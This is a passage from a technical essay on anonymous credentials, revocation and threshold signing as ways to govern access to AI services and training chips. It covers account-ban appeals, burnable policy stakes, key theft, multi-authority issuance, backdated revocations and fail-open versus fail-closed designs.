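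Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Users filed 52,000 appeals in that period, and 1,700 succeeded. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reports 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 successful appeals. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period.

These figures cover Anthropic's services generally and don't include the number of wrongful bans. Anthropic made about 1,700 mistakes in the second half of the year if every unchallenged ban was correct, and about 47,000 if mistakes were as common among unchallenged bans as among appealed ones. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so their success rate depends on how willing it is to overrule its own staff.

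Anonymous holders may also have to identify themselves to defend a request. The security tester can prove in zero knowledge that they sent the disputed request, because only the sender knows the number used to generate its nullifier. But to prove that the request was legitimate, the tester has to produce the hospital's contract, which names them. A participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal raised the same problem with billing, where a customer can't dispute a charge without giving up anonymity. An independent appeals body could read the contract and send the provider only its verdict.

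### A stake the provider can burn but not collect

Crapis and Buterin want to penalise policy violations without paying the provider to find them. Their design therefore requires a policy stake, *S*, separate from the deposit *D* that a customer can lose through double use. If the provider decides that a request broke its rules, it can have *S* burned (destroyed) but can't keep the money. Each burn appears on the blockchain with the request's nullifier, so the public can see how often the provider burns stakes.

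If *D* and *S* are each $100, a provider that invents a violation gains nothing directly, while one that could collect *S* would gain $100. One participant in the discussion concluded that this removes the incentive to fabricate violations. It removes the most obvious incentive, but several others remain:

- The provider may want to get rid of a critic, a competitor or an unprofitable customer.
- It may burn stakes on weak evidence to show a government that it is strict, since a mistake costs the customer $100 and the provider very little.
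- It can threaten to burn the stake unless the customer pays. A customer who believes the threat would be better off paying $60 than losing $100.
- If the stake is in a cryptocurrency that the provider also owns, burning some of it may make the rest slightly more valuable.

Public records of the burns are a limited safeguard because the provider may attach evidence, or a hash of it, but doesn't have to. If it burned 40 stakes in a million requests, observers would know the rate but not whether the 40 customers deserved the penalty. They would learn more if an independent reviewer had to approve each burn, or if the provider had to pay a fee for each one. A fee would also discourage justified penalties, so it would have to be small.

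The published steps also have a technical gap. The provider gives the contract a nullifier, and the contract is supposed to burn the stake of the customer who made the request, but the nullifier is designed to hide which deposit belongs to the request. One repair would be to make customers prove, before they withdraw the stake *S*, that none of the penalised requests was theirs, much as holders do with a BLAC blocklist. A customer who could not prove this would lose the stake when trying to withdraw it.

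### Splitting the issuer's key

An issuer can revoke access unfairly without accusing anyone, by refusing to renew a credential or signing a revocation notice for no good reason. The dispute over remote disablement of AI chips is partly about the same risk. Threshold signing divides the signing key into shares, which limits what one person or organisation can do.

Suppose the key is 42 and three organisations each hold a share of it, with any two shares enough to sign. A dealer chooses a line that equals 42 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 42 + 17*x*, and gives each organisation one of the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. As in double-use detection, it takes two points to recover the key.

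The organisations don't need to reassemble the key to sign. In one type of signature, the signer turns the message into a number *h* and computes *h*⁴². The first organisation computes *h*⁵⁹ and the second computes *h*⁷⁶. Anyone can then square the first result and divide by the second:

(*h*⁵⁹)² ÷ *h*⁷⁶ = *h*¹¹⁸⁻⁷⁶ = *h*⁴².

Verifiers see an ordinary signature and don't need to know that two organisations made it. The organisations can also generate their shares jointly, so no dealer ever knows the whole key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, June 2024) is an internet specification for a different type of signature.

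Requiring more signers makes abuse harder but also makes timely renewal harder. For illustration, suppose each signer independently has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse the key and a 10% chance of being unavailable on the day of a renewal.

| Signers required | Chance that enough would abuse the key | Chance that a renewal fails | Signers who can block a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 1 |
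| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 2 |

The last column matters most when the issuer revokes access by withholding renewals, as with chip licences. If three governments restrain each other by requiring all three signatures, no two of them can issue a licence improperly, but any one of them can cut off every holder by refusing to sign. With *t* of *n* signatures required, any *n* − *t* + 1 signers can block a renewal. Adding signers while still requiring only a majority reduces the risk of both improper licences and blocked renewals, though this calculation is too optimistic if one government can pressure all the signers.

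The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran into the availability problem in 2025, when one of three trustees lost his share of the key to its election results. The association had required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude, and without the lost share nobody could read the results (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It repeated the election with a two-of-three rule. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that this rule would allow two trustees to collude.

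The keepers of the internet's root signing key have had more practice. This key supports DNSSEC, which lets computers check that the data behind a web address is genuine. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), activating the device that holds the key requires at least three of seven smart cards, which are kept in safe-deposit boxes. In February 2020, a safe malfunctioned the day before a signing ceremony. Three cardholders could stay a few extra days, and the schedule had room for the delay.

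Two months later the pandemic prevented most cardholders from travelling. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four of them had sent in their safe-deposit keys and staff stood in for them. Domain Incite reported a plan to generate keys for nine months at once instead of three. Without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July. These measures protected the service but made it somewhat less secure, because fewer independent people took part and keys prepared so far ahead carry the same kind of risk as a stockpile of chip licences.

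### When someone steals the issuer's key

A thief with the issuer's key can sign new credentials that look exactly like real ones. The thief could write any allowance into a credential, so in the laboratory only the sites' capacity would limit the damage. With 20 chips per site, the maximum would again be 3,000 chip-hours between 9 a.m. and midnight.

The issuer can prepare for theft of its issuing key by keeping a second key offline and using it only to sign statements that name the current issuing key and give it an expiry date. Verifiers trust the second key. If each statement lasts a week, even a disconnected site that receives no warning will stop accepting the thief's credentials within a week. Honest holders will then also need credentials signed with a new key.

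Cancelling only the forged credentials is difficult because a thief who steals the key on Wednesday can sign a credential and date it Monday. The issuer can send the sites a list of the credentials it issued, and the sites can refuse all others. This doesn't work for blind tokens because the issuer never saw their serial numbers. It has to cancel all of them and find a way to compensate honest holders.

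In Li and colleagues' scheme, the authority replaces part of its key every period and uses that part to produce the component that credentials need for the period. Someone who stole only an old part could not use it to update credentials for the current period, but someone who also stole the long-term part could do more damage.

### Issuance by several authorities

Threshold signing requires the signers to set up a shared key together and to coordinate again when the members change. *Blind Multisignatures for Anonymous Tokens with Decentralized Issuance* (Karantaidou, Renawi and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which each authority generates its own key. The holder collects a blind signature from each authority separately and combines them into one compact signature. Even if all the authorities pool their records, they can't link the token to the person who obtained it. Someone who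 steals one authority's key can't create tokens that also need the others' signatures.

The combined signature shows which authorities took part. If one authority keeps approving people who misuse their tokens, verifiers can stop accepting its signature. But holders are anonymous only among people whose tokens were signed by the same authorities. If there are nine authorities and each token needs signatures from three, there are 84 possible combinations, so 8,400 holders spread evenly among them would each be in a group of only 100.

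In Li and colleagues' design, authorities can have different weights, and a verifier can require a minimum total weight. A national health regulator might have a weight of three and a university a weight of one. The holder can prove in zero knowledge that the total meets the minimum, and an extension hides which authorities signed. In their tests, presenting a credential combined from 128 authorities took about 11 milliseconds.

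Whoever sets the weights has considerable power, and Li and colleagues leave open who that would be. If verifiers require four points and the regulator's weight drops from three to two, everyone approved by only the regulator and one university loses access in the next period, even though nobody has revoked their credentials or accused them of anything.

### Conflicting and backdated revocations

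With several authorities and no central ledger, sites can receive contradictory messages. Suppose one authority revokes a researcher's credential and another reinstates it. Site 3 receives the revocation last, and site 7 receives the reinstatement last. If each site follows the last message it received, they will disagree about whether the credential is valid, even though both have received the same messages.

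The simplest solution is to make revocation permanent. Each site keeps every valid revocation it receives, and sites merge their lists when they connect, so the order in which revocations arrive doesn't matter. A researcher who wins an appeal gets a new credential with a new serial number. But any authority with the right to revoke can force a holder to appeal and replace a credential, so the sites might require signatures from two authorities on each revocation.

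If only one authority controls a credential's status, it can number its messages, and sites can follow the message with the highest number they have seen. This lets the authority reinstate a revoked credential without issuing a new one. If the authority, or someone with its key, signs two different messages with the same number, anyone who has both can prove the conflict. Until the conflict is resolved, sites should refuse the credential if wrongly accepting it would be dangerous.

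Dates are less reliable than numbers because the signer chooses them. If a laboratory uses 200 chip-hours between 9 a.m. and noon, the issuer could try to avoid honouring them by signing a revocation at noon, dating it 9 a.m., and claiming that the use was unauthorised.

Other records can narrow down when the issuer really signed the revocation. If site 3 includes a hash of the revocation in a batch that the other sites receive at 1 p.m., the revocation existed by then. If the revocation has to include an unpredictable number that an independent service published at noon, the issuer can't have signed it earlier. Together, these place the signature between noon and 1 p.m. without a ledger of every use. This works only if the independent service is honest and the issuer was able to receive its number.

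A rule about liability can make backdating less useful. The sites could treat a revocation as ending access only from the moment they receive it, and not penalise a holder for earlier use that a site accepted in good faith. The issuer would then bear the consequences of a slow message. A holder who rushed to use up the allowance after learning of the revocation could still be liable, but the issuer would have to prove that the holder had received notice.

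### Failing open or closed

When a verifier can't get fresh information, it can fail open (keep granting access) or fail closed (refuse access). The better choice depends on what the credential controls.

Suppose a hospital runs a model on its own servers to flag possible strokes on brain scans, and loses its connection to the issuer for six hours. If the service fails closed, doctors have to read every scan without the model, and some patients may wait longer for treatment. If it fails open, a recently dismissed employee might use the model for six more hours. Failing open is clearly better here, as long as the service grants access only to the diagnostic model.

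A large training run can usually be paused. If a developer is using 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a six-hour stop costs $180,000 in idle chips. The developer also loses any work since the last saved copy of the model, so the chips should give a warning and allow time to save before they halt. But if the run continues after the issuer has revoked access, nobody can reliably undo the result, because the developer may have hidden a copy of the model.

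The length of the outage also matters. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, these 10,000 chips perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in six hours, or 2% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. In three days they would reach 26%. A grace period of a few hours would therefore add little to most large runs, though it could be enough to finish one that was almost complete.

An attacker can exploit a system whether it fails open or fails closed when it can't check for revocations. If a service fails open and keeps accepting credentials, someone with a revoked credential could cut the service's cable and keep using it. If a training cluster fails closed and stops working, a competitor could cut its cable to stop the run. A fixed grace period limits how long the first attack works and gives the victim of the second some time to restore the connection.

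The issuer should write these limits into the credential before any outage. The hospital's credential might let the diagnostic model run for up to 72 hours without contact, at no more than 200 scans an hour. The training licence might allow four hours and then require the chips to save their work and stop. The verifier can enforce both rules offline if the hospital and the developer can't tamper with its clock.
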